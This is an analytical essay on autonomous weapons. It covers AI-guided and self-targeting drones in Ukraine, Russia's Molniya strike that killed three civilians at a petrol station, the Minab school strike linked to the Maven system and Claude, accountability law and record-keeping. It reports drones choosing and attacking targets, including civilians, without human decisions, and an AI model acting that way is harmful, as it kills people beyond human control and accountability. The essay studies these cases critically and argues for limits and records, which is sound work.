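Terminal guidance lets a drone complete its attack after the link fails, when the operator can no longer call it off. Litnarovych (2026) reports in *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* that software takes over for the final several hundred metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, which is long enough for someone to walk up to the target vehicle.

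When software only recognizes targets, the operator still decides whether to attack, but automation bias can affect that decision. If the software also selects the target, the operator may never see what the drone attacks. All the human decisions then come before launch, in what Wood calls the policy loop.

### What Ukraine has fielded

Ukraine has adopted the first step on a large scale. The newsletter Trench Art reports that AI terminal guidance spread to short-range FPV drones in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The gain in accuracy explains why it spread so quickly. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimated in 2025 that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Nobody has published a controlled comparison, and an army may save its better drones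 for easier targets, but that is unlikely to explain so large an improvement.

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian airfields with quadcopter drones guided by both pilots and software. It had smuggled the drones deep into Russia in lorries. According to Just Security, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. If a drone lost its signal, it could correct its own course, recognise and rank targets with its camera, and carry on. The drones were semi-autonomous under the American definition because people had chosen the groups of aircraft. Parked bombers were also easy targets for the software because they don't move and look distinctive.

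The Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, is harder to classify. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in the three months to September 2026. A defence source told her that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. This could mean that software steered the drone into a vehicle an operator had marked, or that the software itself found the vehicle.

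Ukraine's defence ministry gave more detail about its mid-range drones generally in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026). If the target is an air defence position, the ministry said, the software identifies the launcher or radar and "automatically designates the target", so a person chooses the position and the software chooses the object within it. The ministry also said the software can tell real equipment from decoys, but it gave no error rate.

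Ukraine uses similar software against drones in the air. Varenikova (2026) reported in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November. With more autonomy, the interceptors could launch as soon as radar detected an attack.

### Weapons that reportedly chose their own targets

The earliest disputed case is the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya in 2020. In 2021, a United Nations panel listed it among the weapons used to hunt commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

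STM, the manufacturer, says that a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's strikes. The panel's wording doesn't settle whether this is true, because it describes how the weapons were programmed, not what happened in any particular attack. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 without an operator's decision. A drone with terminal guidance also doesn't need a connection at the end of its flight, so the lack of a connection can't show who chose the target.

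There is more technical evidence about the V2U, a Russian drone. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself and that Russia was using it around Sumy, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (2025). The drone carries a camera and a small Nvidia computer. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that it could use them to recognise targets and to find its way by matching the ground below with stored images.

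But the V2U also has a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card. 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site, notes that a pilot could fly it by video over that connection, so the drone's presence over Sumy does not show that software chose its targets. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records attacks on groups of people, including at markets. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is weak evidence of who or what chose those people as targets.

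In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test from around the middle of 2024 in which ten of his company's quadcopters flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, cut their links and switched to what he called "Terminator mode". In AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he says that there was no video and that "everything it sees will be killed" in the chosen area. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers there, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The account comes from Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The conclusion that his quadcopters killed the soldiers is an inference from where the bodies were.

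The strongest evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, where a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its own exact target there, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way and exploded. One of the dead was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

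Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that nobody was flying the drone. It had a camera but no antenna, and none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer that Russia had not encrypted, and said its code showed what kinds of objects the drone would attack. Reporters photographed the same type of computer in two other drones from these attacks, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Only Ukrainian officials had examined the code, but the missing antennas rule out a pilot controlling the drone by radio.

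It is less clear whether this drone selected its target in the American sense. A person chose the petrol station, and the tanks at one station might count as a "specific target group". The Ukrainian ministry describes a similar division of work for an air defence position, but that is a military target. Local air defence officials say Russia has aimed these tests at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, so sending the drone there was probably unlawful however well its software worked.

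### The argument from competition

One argument that war will remove human control is that a person needs time to decide and a link to the weapon, and an enemy can exploit both. A side that does without the person attacks faster and in greater numbers, so the other side must do the same or lose. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by removing human control whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept it.

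Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues that if one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, the other will feel compelled to automate its defence, and the fighting could escalate before anyone can intervene. The head of the AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry says in NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* that Ukraine must make decisions faster than the enemy and that AI is a matter of "our survival".

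The argument works only if removing the person benefits the side that does it. That may be true of some steps towards autonomy and not others, as an example with invented figures, starting from the middle of CSIS's estimates, shows. Suppose that an army sends 100 drones against vehicles protected by jammers. If pilots steer to the end, 15 hit. If pilots still choose the targets but terminal guidance steers the final approach, 75 hit. Now suppose that software chooses the targets too, and that it attacks as reliably but a tenth of its choices are wrecks, decoys or the army's own vehicles. About 68 drones then hit something useful, seven fewer than when pilots chose the targets.

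An army might still let drones select their own targets to save pilots' time and protect their lives. If each flight occupies a pilot for half an hour, 100 flights take 50 hours of skilled work. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* reports that Ukrainian front-line units have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and drone pilots have become prime targets. Ukraine's near-term aim, however, is to let pilots fly drones from anywhere in the country, which would protect them while keeping them at the controls. Autonomous selection has a clearer advantage where the link fails before anyone can see a target, because terminal guidance only works after a pilot has marked one.

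Even when the link is jammed, an army can send a drone to attack a fuel depot, because the drone needs only coordinates and a way to navigate. Rozouvan relays remarks by a Russian security source, quoted by Tass, who said that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly preprogrammed routes, while some of those sent against high-value targets remain under active control. If that is right, Ukraine keeps a person involved in some of the strikes where a mistake would waste the most.

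### How far competition has gone

Some of the facts support the argument. Ukraine says Russia has been testing self-targeting drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukraine was running similar tests in occupied Crimea. Meduza had found no reports of deaths from the Crimea tests.

Ukraine's official limit is also under pressure. According to Small Wars Journal, the country prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Read literally, that would forbid the terminal guidance its troops use every day. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes a narrower and more plausible ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, and reports that officials were already discussing with drone companies how to relax it. Under the self-restraint argument,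 we would expect this of a limit that a state at war has set for itself.

But autonomous selection has spread more slowly than the argument implies. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated its 2024 test. In November 2026, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that, according to activists, drones had struck independently in select instances but had not been widely rolled out. These activists want a ban, so they have no reason to play down the danger. If removing the person had brought a decisive advantage in 2024, it is unlikely that two armies fighting for every village would still have been only testing it two years later.

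Their reasons for holding back are mostly practical. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers fight close together and may wear similar uniforms, so a machine that shoots at every soldier may shoot its own side. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes DevDroid, a Ukrainian company whose remotely controlled machine guns use AI to track people. The company could let the guns fire automatically but has not, because it fears friendly fire and wants more experience at the front first.

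Poor recognition and cost also matter. In 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Transformer mentions short battery lives and lower accuracy than skilled pilots achieve. The Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone sells for a few hundred dollars, which is little for a long-range drone but could nearly double the price of the cheapest FPV drones.

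Most of these limits will weaken, because computers get cheaper and software that can't follow a truck one year may be able to the next. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within a few years. She worries that the incentives to deploy them will push aside human decisions about proportionate force and civilian safety.

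The risk of friendly fire will remain a reason for caution only where an army has its own troops in the area. Russia tested its drones over a Ukrainian city, where a recognition error could not kill a Russian soldier.

An army can also compete without copying its opponent's weapons. The best answer to a swarm of autonomous attack drones is a large number of cheap interceptors, which may need to act faster than a person can. Interceptors attack machines in the air, so a mistake usually does less harm than one on the ground, although the Patriot shootdowns show that it can still kill a crew. An army that automates its interceptors need not also automate attacks on people. Competition is a strong argument for autonomy in air defence but a much weaker one for autonomy in strikes on soldiers or buildings, where the main benefits are saving pilots and reaching places that a signal can't.

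### Controls that need no link

A weapon's boundary, time limit and target list still work after the radio link is lost, because people set them before launch. So does a mechanism that destroys or disarms the weapon if it finds no target before time runs out.

A time limit is the most dependable of these, since it needs only a clock, and an empty battery enforces a limit of its own. It also protects people in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter an area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives while the drone is hunting is about 12 percent if it hunts for 15 minutes and 95 percent if it hunts for six hours. (With an average of *m* arrivals, the chance is 1 − e^−*m*.)

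A boundary is less dependable because the drone has to determine its own position. Jamming that cuts the radio link often blocks satellite navigation too, so the drone may have to compare the ground with stored pictures, which snow or bomb damage can make outdated. A boundary also protects only people outside it. Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters had a bounded area, and by his account they were meant to kill everything they found there.

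A list of target types depends on recognition, the least certain part of the system. Self-destruction can also fail. Some of the AI-guided drones Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia did not explode, which gave the investigators their evidence but left live explosives in a city.

Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. The comparison is fair when it comes to losing the radio link, and it can even favour the drone. Kramer reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a drone with a camera can recognise that its target is missing and hold fire, while a shell hits whatever is below it.

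The comparison with artillery fails because a person using a drone has to know much more at launch. A gunner picks a target point, and the shell usually lands near it within a minute or so. If the shell could miss by 200 metres and harm people 50 metres from where it bursts, the gunner has to know who is within 250 metres of the target, an area of about 0.2 square kilometres. A commander who lets a drone hunt in a square two kilometres on each side has to know who is in an area about twenty times as large, for as long as the drone is flying.

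The two weapons also fail in different ways. Shells scatter around the aiming point in a pattern gunners have measured for more than a century. A recognition error sends the drone accurately to the wrong object, and every drone with the same software is likely to make the same error. If the training images included no ambulances under camouflage nets, the whole fleet may mistake them for army trucks.

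A mine is the closer comparison, because it waits and the victim sets it off. Sass, in *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, describes "sleeping drones" that both sides leave on the ground for hours until a target appears. If software decided when to attack, such a drone would be a mine that could fly. It would stay dangerous for far less time than a mine, because its battery would run down, and it could ignore a tractor that would set off an anti-tank mine. But an army can mark, fence and map a minefield so that people know to stay out, and it can't fence off the whole area a drone could reach.

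Such rules can also set precise limits, as those for mines do. A 1996 protocol to the CCW requires at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A separate treaty bans anti-personnel mines altogether, though several of Russia's neighbours have left it. No agreed limits exist for autonomous drones, but an army could set its own and require testers to measure, for example, how often a drone leaves its area or fails to disarm.

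These controls would make an autonomous drone safer if the army using it wanted to spare civilians. They would have done little in Zaporizhzhia, where, according to the Ukrainian account, people gave the drone a single petrol station to attack and trained it to recognise propane tanks. A smaller area or a shorter target list would not have corrected that choice.

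## Who answers when an attack goes wrong?

An inquiry cannot change an attack once the weapon is beyond its operator's control, but it may change the next one. Roff and Moyes argued that people take more care if they expect consequences for a mistake. Commanders and operators will expect consequences only if they usually follow, but the law makes them hard to impose.

### What each route must prove

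To convict an operator of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove the operator's state of mind as well as the deaths. Additional Protocol I treats an attack on civilians as a grave breach if the attacker acted "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary on the protocol takes this to include recklessness, which means knowing that the targets may be civilians and firing anyway. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the same standard in 2003 when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. Negligence, or failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed, is not enough. The standard at the International Criminal Court (ICC) is harder to meet. Its statute covers "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and its judges have generally held that recklessness does not amount to intent. By either standard, an operator who honestly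 mistakes a school for a barracks, and has no reason to suspect the mistake, has not committed a war crime.

Under command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of a subordinate's crime. The prosecutor must prove that the subordinate committed the crime and that the commander had effective control over the subordinate, knew or should have known of the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but the charge still depends on a subordinate's crime. A machine cannot commit a crime, and an operator who made an honest mistake has not committed one. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander with ordering the attack, but would then have to prove the commander's own intent or recklessness.

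A state is responsible if its forces breach one of its international obligations, usually even if they didn't intend to. For example, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and they can breach that duty through carelessness. But if they made every feasible check and were still wrong, there may be no breach, and then the state owes nothing.

A claimant also needs a court, and the International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there in 1989 over the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down, relying on two treaties for jurisdiction. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, about $250,000 for each death, without admitting legal liability. The United States has since withdrawn from one of the two treaties.

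Victims can also sue the company that made the weapon, but must normally prove that a defect caused the harm. In the United States, a military contractor is not liable if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. Relatives of people on the Iranian airliner sued the makers of the Vincennes's Aegis system as well as the government. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people American forces fire on in combat, even by mistake. Crootof (2026) adds in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the government shields contractors from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the losses from defects.

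Military discipline requires the least proof. Under American military law, neglecting a duty can be an offence even without intent to do harm, and a superior can reprimand people or remove them from their posts without a trial. But the chain of command decides whether to pursue a case, and senior officers may prefer to blame a junior one. After the second Patriot shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand that Hawley thought was unfair.

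### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons could cause deaths for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender.

The programmers could reply that the machine had learned from experience and that they had warned the military it might act unpredictably. The commander could say that nobody could have foreseen or controlled the machine's choice. Sparrow thought this excuse grew stronger as machines became more autonomous. Punishing the machine would make no sense, because it cannot suffer. He concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for each death.

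Sparrow was writing about machines that make choices for reasons of their own, and he accepted that commanders remain responsible for less independent weapons. His argument therefore has little force against a weapon like Wood's tank hunter, whose limits a commander can learn and plan around. But even with simple weapons, the rules on intent mean that a commander may be morally to blame for a careless launch without having committed a crime.

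One reply is that whoever deploys a weapon knowing its error rate may be reckless. Suppose a weapon attacks a wrong target once in every 1,000 engagements on average, and a commander orders 10,000 engagements. The commander can expect about ten wrong attacks, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. The commander knows this beforehand, though not which attacks will go wrong.

Knowing a weapon's average error rate can't be enough to make a commander guilty, since every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing and the law still allows armies to use weapons. A prosecutor would have to show that the risk was unjustified, for example because the commander skipped an easy check or used the weapon where it was known to be unreliable. The Pentagon had accuracy figures for Maven. Air Force Times cites data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showing that the software identified objects correctly about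 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

The software has changed since then, and recognising an object is not the same as judging whether it is a lawful target. But a commander who had seen those figures and approved a strike in a snowstorm relying only on the software could hardly claim to be surprised by a mistake. This reply closes much of the gap in courts that can convict for recklessness, but not at the ICC.

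Another reply is that the state remains responsible whatever its operators intended. That is correct when someone has broken a rule, but Crootof is concerned with accidents in which no one has. She thinks criminal law is right to require wilfulness, but that this leaves a loophole, because a careless military can always say that accidents happen in war. In her earlier work on "war torts" she proposed that states pay for harm to civilians without proof of fault. A family would have to show only that the state's attack caused the death, whether the operator, the software or an old map was to blame. The state would therefore have a reason to improve all three.

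The proposal needs the consent of the states that would have to pay, and its effect would depend on how much they pay. If payments are small, a military can treat them as a minor operating cost.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Staff had heard that the war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, quotes a Red Crescent doctor who said that staff moved some pupils into the prayer room for safety after the first missile. The next missile hit that area, and few of them survived.

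By October, Airwars had identified at least 157 of the dead by name. Of these, 123 were children, none older than 13. In April, the local Iranian prosecutor gave a total of 156, including a fetus. Officials had earlier said 168, and some news reports give 175. Most reports call the school a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys among the 120 pupils who died.

The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. In March an American official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of the military's damage assessment had pointed to the same conclusion within a week of the attack. The government has not formally accepted responsibility, but it has said the attack "correlated" with its strikes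 on a nearby naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. President Trump first suggested Iran was to blame. In late June he said, "I don't think it was us," and in July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause.

The number of missiles is less certain. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation that found two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three missiles for the whole compound.

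A Tomahawk aimed at a building flies to a location people chose beforehand, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon as Directive 3000.09 defines one. If AI played any part, it was in choosing and checking the target.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the naval base. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite picture from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the note had no effect because the analyst had used a tool not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards,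 but nobody corrected the entry.

Other safeguards could still have caught the error. According to Cohen's sources, the databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", to have enough targets ready for the start of the war. American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command used it.

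The Pentagon also keeps lists of schools, hospitals and other places its forces must not strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) quotes Wes Bryant, a former official at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. He said staff knew these lists were out of date and that cuts to the centre had stopped work on updating them. According to Erfan, Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

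### Maven, Claude and the pace of the campaign

Central Command ran the campaign with the Maven Smart System. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons for them. Anthropic's Claude was one component of Maven (Defense One, 2026), so it did not direct the strikes by itself. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

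*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, counts 13,500 American strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them.

Officials have said throughout that people make the decisions. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools helped "our leaders" to make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". That month The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted remarks that the tools cut hours or days to "seconds". Elke Schwarz, who co-wrote the reply to Heller, told MyJoyOnline that such speed leaves very little time to verify that a target is not civilian.

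No public evidence contradicts the official claim that people approved the targets, but the school was hit anyway. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a 16 September hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. Minab supports them on one point, which is that an approving officer who relies on the same database as the software will repeat the database's mistakes, even with plenty of time.

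The base at Minab had been in the same place for years, so speed was a poor reason not to check a recent photograph. Planners could have left strikes on doubtful buildings until later in the campaign while someone examined them.

### Did AI cause the mistake?

Within weeks, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans had made the error (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, according to Erfan's summary, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI, outdated intelligence and the staff cuts had all contributed to it. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about a target, but it did not do so for Minab.

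The two accounts are compatible. There is no public evidence that software misidentified the school as a naval building. People had entered the mistake years earlier, and their successors may have trusted Maven to find it, which would be automation bias. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, therefore goes further than the findings he describes.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people had missed. The change shows that an automatic check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the old version was defective. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely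 ask for such features and so do not get them.

The public still does not know whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, or whether staff took it from an older list. It also does not know whether anyone saw a warning about this particular building, who approved the strike, or how long that person spent on the decision.

### What has happened to the inquiry

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept it for review. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Most of the pressure came from Democrats,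 but Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, also said Congress had not received enough information. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. It has not announced any punishment.

Cohen also reports that by early July nobody had ordered a third-stage damage assessment for Minab. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) almost always carries out this stage, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence, after a notable strike. One source linked its absence to the agency's assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, which had contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. But another official told Cohen that the general's inquiry replaced the third stage and needed extra time because the failures went back years.

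That explanation could justify a slow report, but not keeping the interviews from other officers, as Central Command reportedly did, while American forces were still using the same databases to bomb Iran.

The legal routes look no more promising. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for an investigation into whether those responsible should have known that the building was a school and would be full of children before midday. It also called for the prosecution of anyone guilty of a war crime. Erfan relays a United Nations view that the strike probably met the legal definition of a war crime. The bypassed warnings would be a prosecutor's best evidence, since someone who overrides a warning knows there is a risk. But if the warnings covered thousands of targets, the defence would reply that nobody had reason to suspect this particular building. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the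 ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for the war, but that would also expose Iranian officials to investigation.

The case against the state is stronger. An up-to-date satellite picture would have shown the school, so it is hard to argue that American forces did everything feasible to verify the target. But Iran has no obvious court in which to bring that case, and *Koohi* would be a serious obstacle if the families sued in the United States. That leaves military discipline, which depends on the leaders who cut the civilian-harm staff and are holding the report.

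### Kunduz and Kabul

Two earlier American strikes show what happened when people made similar mistakes without autonomous weapons. On 3 October 2015, a crewed AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people.

Central Command published a redacted report of its inquiry the following April. The crew had been looking for a different building, about 400 metres away, that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, and their data link had failed. They had moved away from their planned position to avoid a suspected missile. They then entered the correct coordinates, but the aircraft's sensors pointed at an empty field, so the crew chose the nearest large building that matched the description. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to the American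 military days before and telephoned officials during the attack, but the aircraft kept firing.

The investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. The military still said the attack was not a war crime, because nobody had known the building was a hospital. It took disciplinary or administrative action against 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges.

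On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a remotely piloted Reaper drone killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Analysts had followed his car for hours and taken the containers in it, which probably held water, for explosives. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the attack a "righteous strike". A New York Times investigation contradicted him, and the Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September.

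Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs). He also found that video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch. But he concluded that nobody had broken the law, and in December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish no one.

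| Strike | People killed | American admission | Findings published | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | Within a week | Redacted report after seven months | 16 people disciplined |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | After 19 days | Summary after two months | No one punished |
| Minab, 2026 | At least 157 | None by late November | None by late November | None announced |

Accountability was therefore already weak before autonomous weapons. Strikes by a crewed aircraft, a piloted drone and a missile aimed by people all had the same legal result, because criminal law seldom covers an honest mistake and the military judged its own conduct. The table also shows that the response was worse after Minab than after Kunduz or Kabul. Political and military leaders made it worse by their own decisions, since no technology prevented them from admitting the strike or publishing the report.

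Autonomy could still make the problem worse. Investigators of the Kunduz and Kabul strikes could ask the crews what they had seen and why they fired. When software chooses the target, there may be nobody who can answer those questions, and everyone involved can also blame the software. Crootof expects officials to be tempted to blame the technology for Minab, but she thinks they would be wrong because the Pentagon designed the process in which people used it.

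Her proposal for payments without fault would have covered all three strikes. But after Kunduz the military paid families about $6,000 for each death. At that rate, compensation for 157 people would total $942,000, well below the price of a single Tomahawk. At the rate of the 1996 settlement, it would total about $39 million, which a military that can pay for thousands of strikes could also afford. Payments would probably change the military's behaviour only if combined with public findings.

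Inquiries can also protect people without punishing anyone. The Kabul strike was one reason the Pentagon adopted its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. As special operations missions harmed civilians less often, they also succeeded more often, so a military that wants to win has its own reason to learn from its mistakes. But only part of the plan survived a change of leadership. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, submit to an independent audit or publish an account after a strike that does grave harm to civilians.

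### The records an inquiry would need

An inquiry may be unable to establish whether AI helped choose a target, as an American strike in Iraq in February 2024 shows. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer had said algorithms helped to find targets for that night's 85 strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence, but his brother said the family received no payment. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, and then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes.

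If a military cannot tell which strikes involved AI, it cannot work out whether AI makes mistakes more or less common. Lewis told O'Connor that the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whoever or whatever made the decision.

The Cove proposes keeping a record of each strike that lists the AI model, its stated confidence, the human checks and any doubts about the training data. Before the strike, the operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each. The unit would then send its records to a higher headquarters, where staff could spot errors that several units had made.

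For a strike like Minab, investigators would need more than this:

- the date and source of each piece of intelligence about the target, and every warning attached to it;
- the name of anyone who overrode a warning, and the reason given;
- the software version and its settings, including the target list and confidence threshold;
- what the software proposed, what the reviewer saw, and how long the reviewer spent on it;
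- the estimate of civilian deaths, and who approved the strike.

For an autonomous weapon, they would also need the sensor data from its final approach, the limits on its operating area and time, and a record of when it lost its link. A weapon that explodes usually destroys its own memory, and jamming can prevent it from transmitting. An army can't count on recovering an unexploded drone, as investigators did in Zaporizhzhia, so it should at least save a copy of the software and settings before launch and have the weapon transmit data whenever it has a signal.

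A language model can give different answers to the same question, so investigators cannot recover its advice by asking again. The military has to save the original question and answer. It should also keep a copy of the model, because by the time an inquiry begins, the supplier may have updated it or the Pentagon may have replaced it, as it is doing with Claude.

Good records can also correct the mistakes of honest witnesses. Several of the Vincennes's crew remembered the Iranian airliner descending towards them, but the ship's data tapes showed that it had been climbing. Writers still disagree about the role of the ship's computer system, Aegis. Kahn and colleagues say that it identified the aircraft correctly, while Crootof says that it displayed the symbol for an Iranian fighter. A saved image of the screen could have settled the question.

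The command that carried out a strike should not hold the only copy of the records. An inspector general could receive them automatically, and the incident repository in the Senate's draft defence act could serve a similar purpose. Commanders may resist, because a log of an overridden warning could prove recklessness, but the log would also protect an officer who had asked for another check and been refused.

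## Can governments bind one another?

A treaty on autonomous weapons would let governments jointly set limits that each state now sets for itself. A state that joined could not lawfully lift a limit by rewriting its own directive, and other states could object if it broke the limit. A treaty is therefore the strongest answer to the self-restraint argument.

Russia prefers that states restrain themselves. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control is important but that states should decide for themselves what form it takes, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

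### Bans on some weapons and limits on the rest

Most governments that want a treaty support a "two-tier approach", which would ban the autonomous weapons most likely to violate the law of war and restrict how forces develop and use the others. In its June 2026 paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the ICRC proposes a version that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly.

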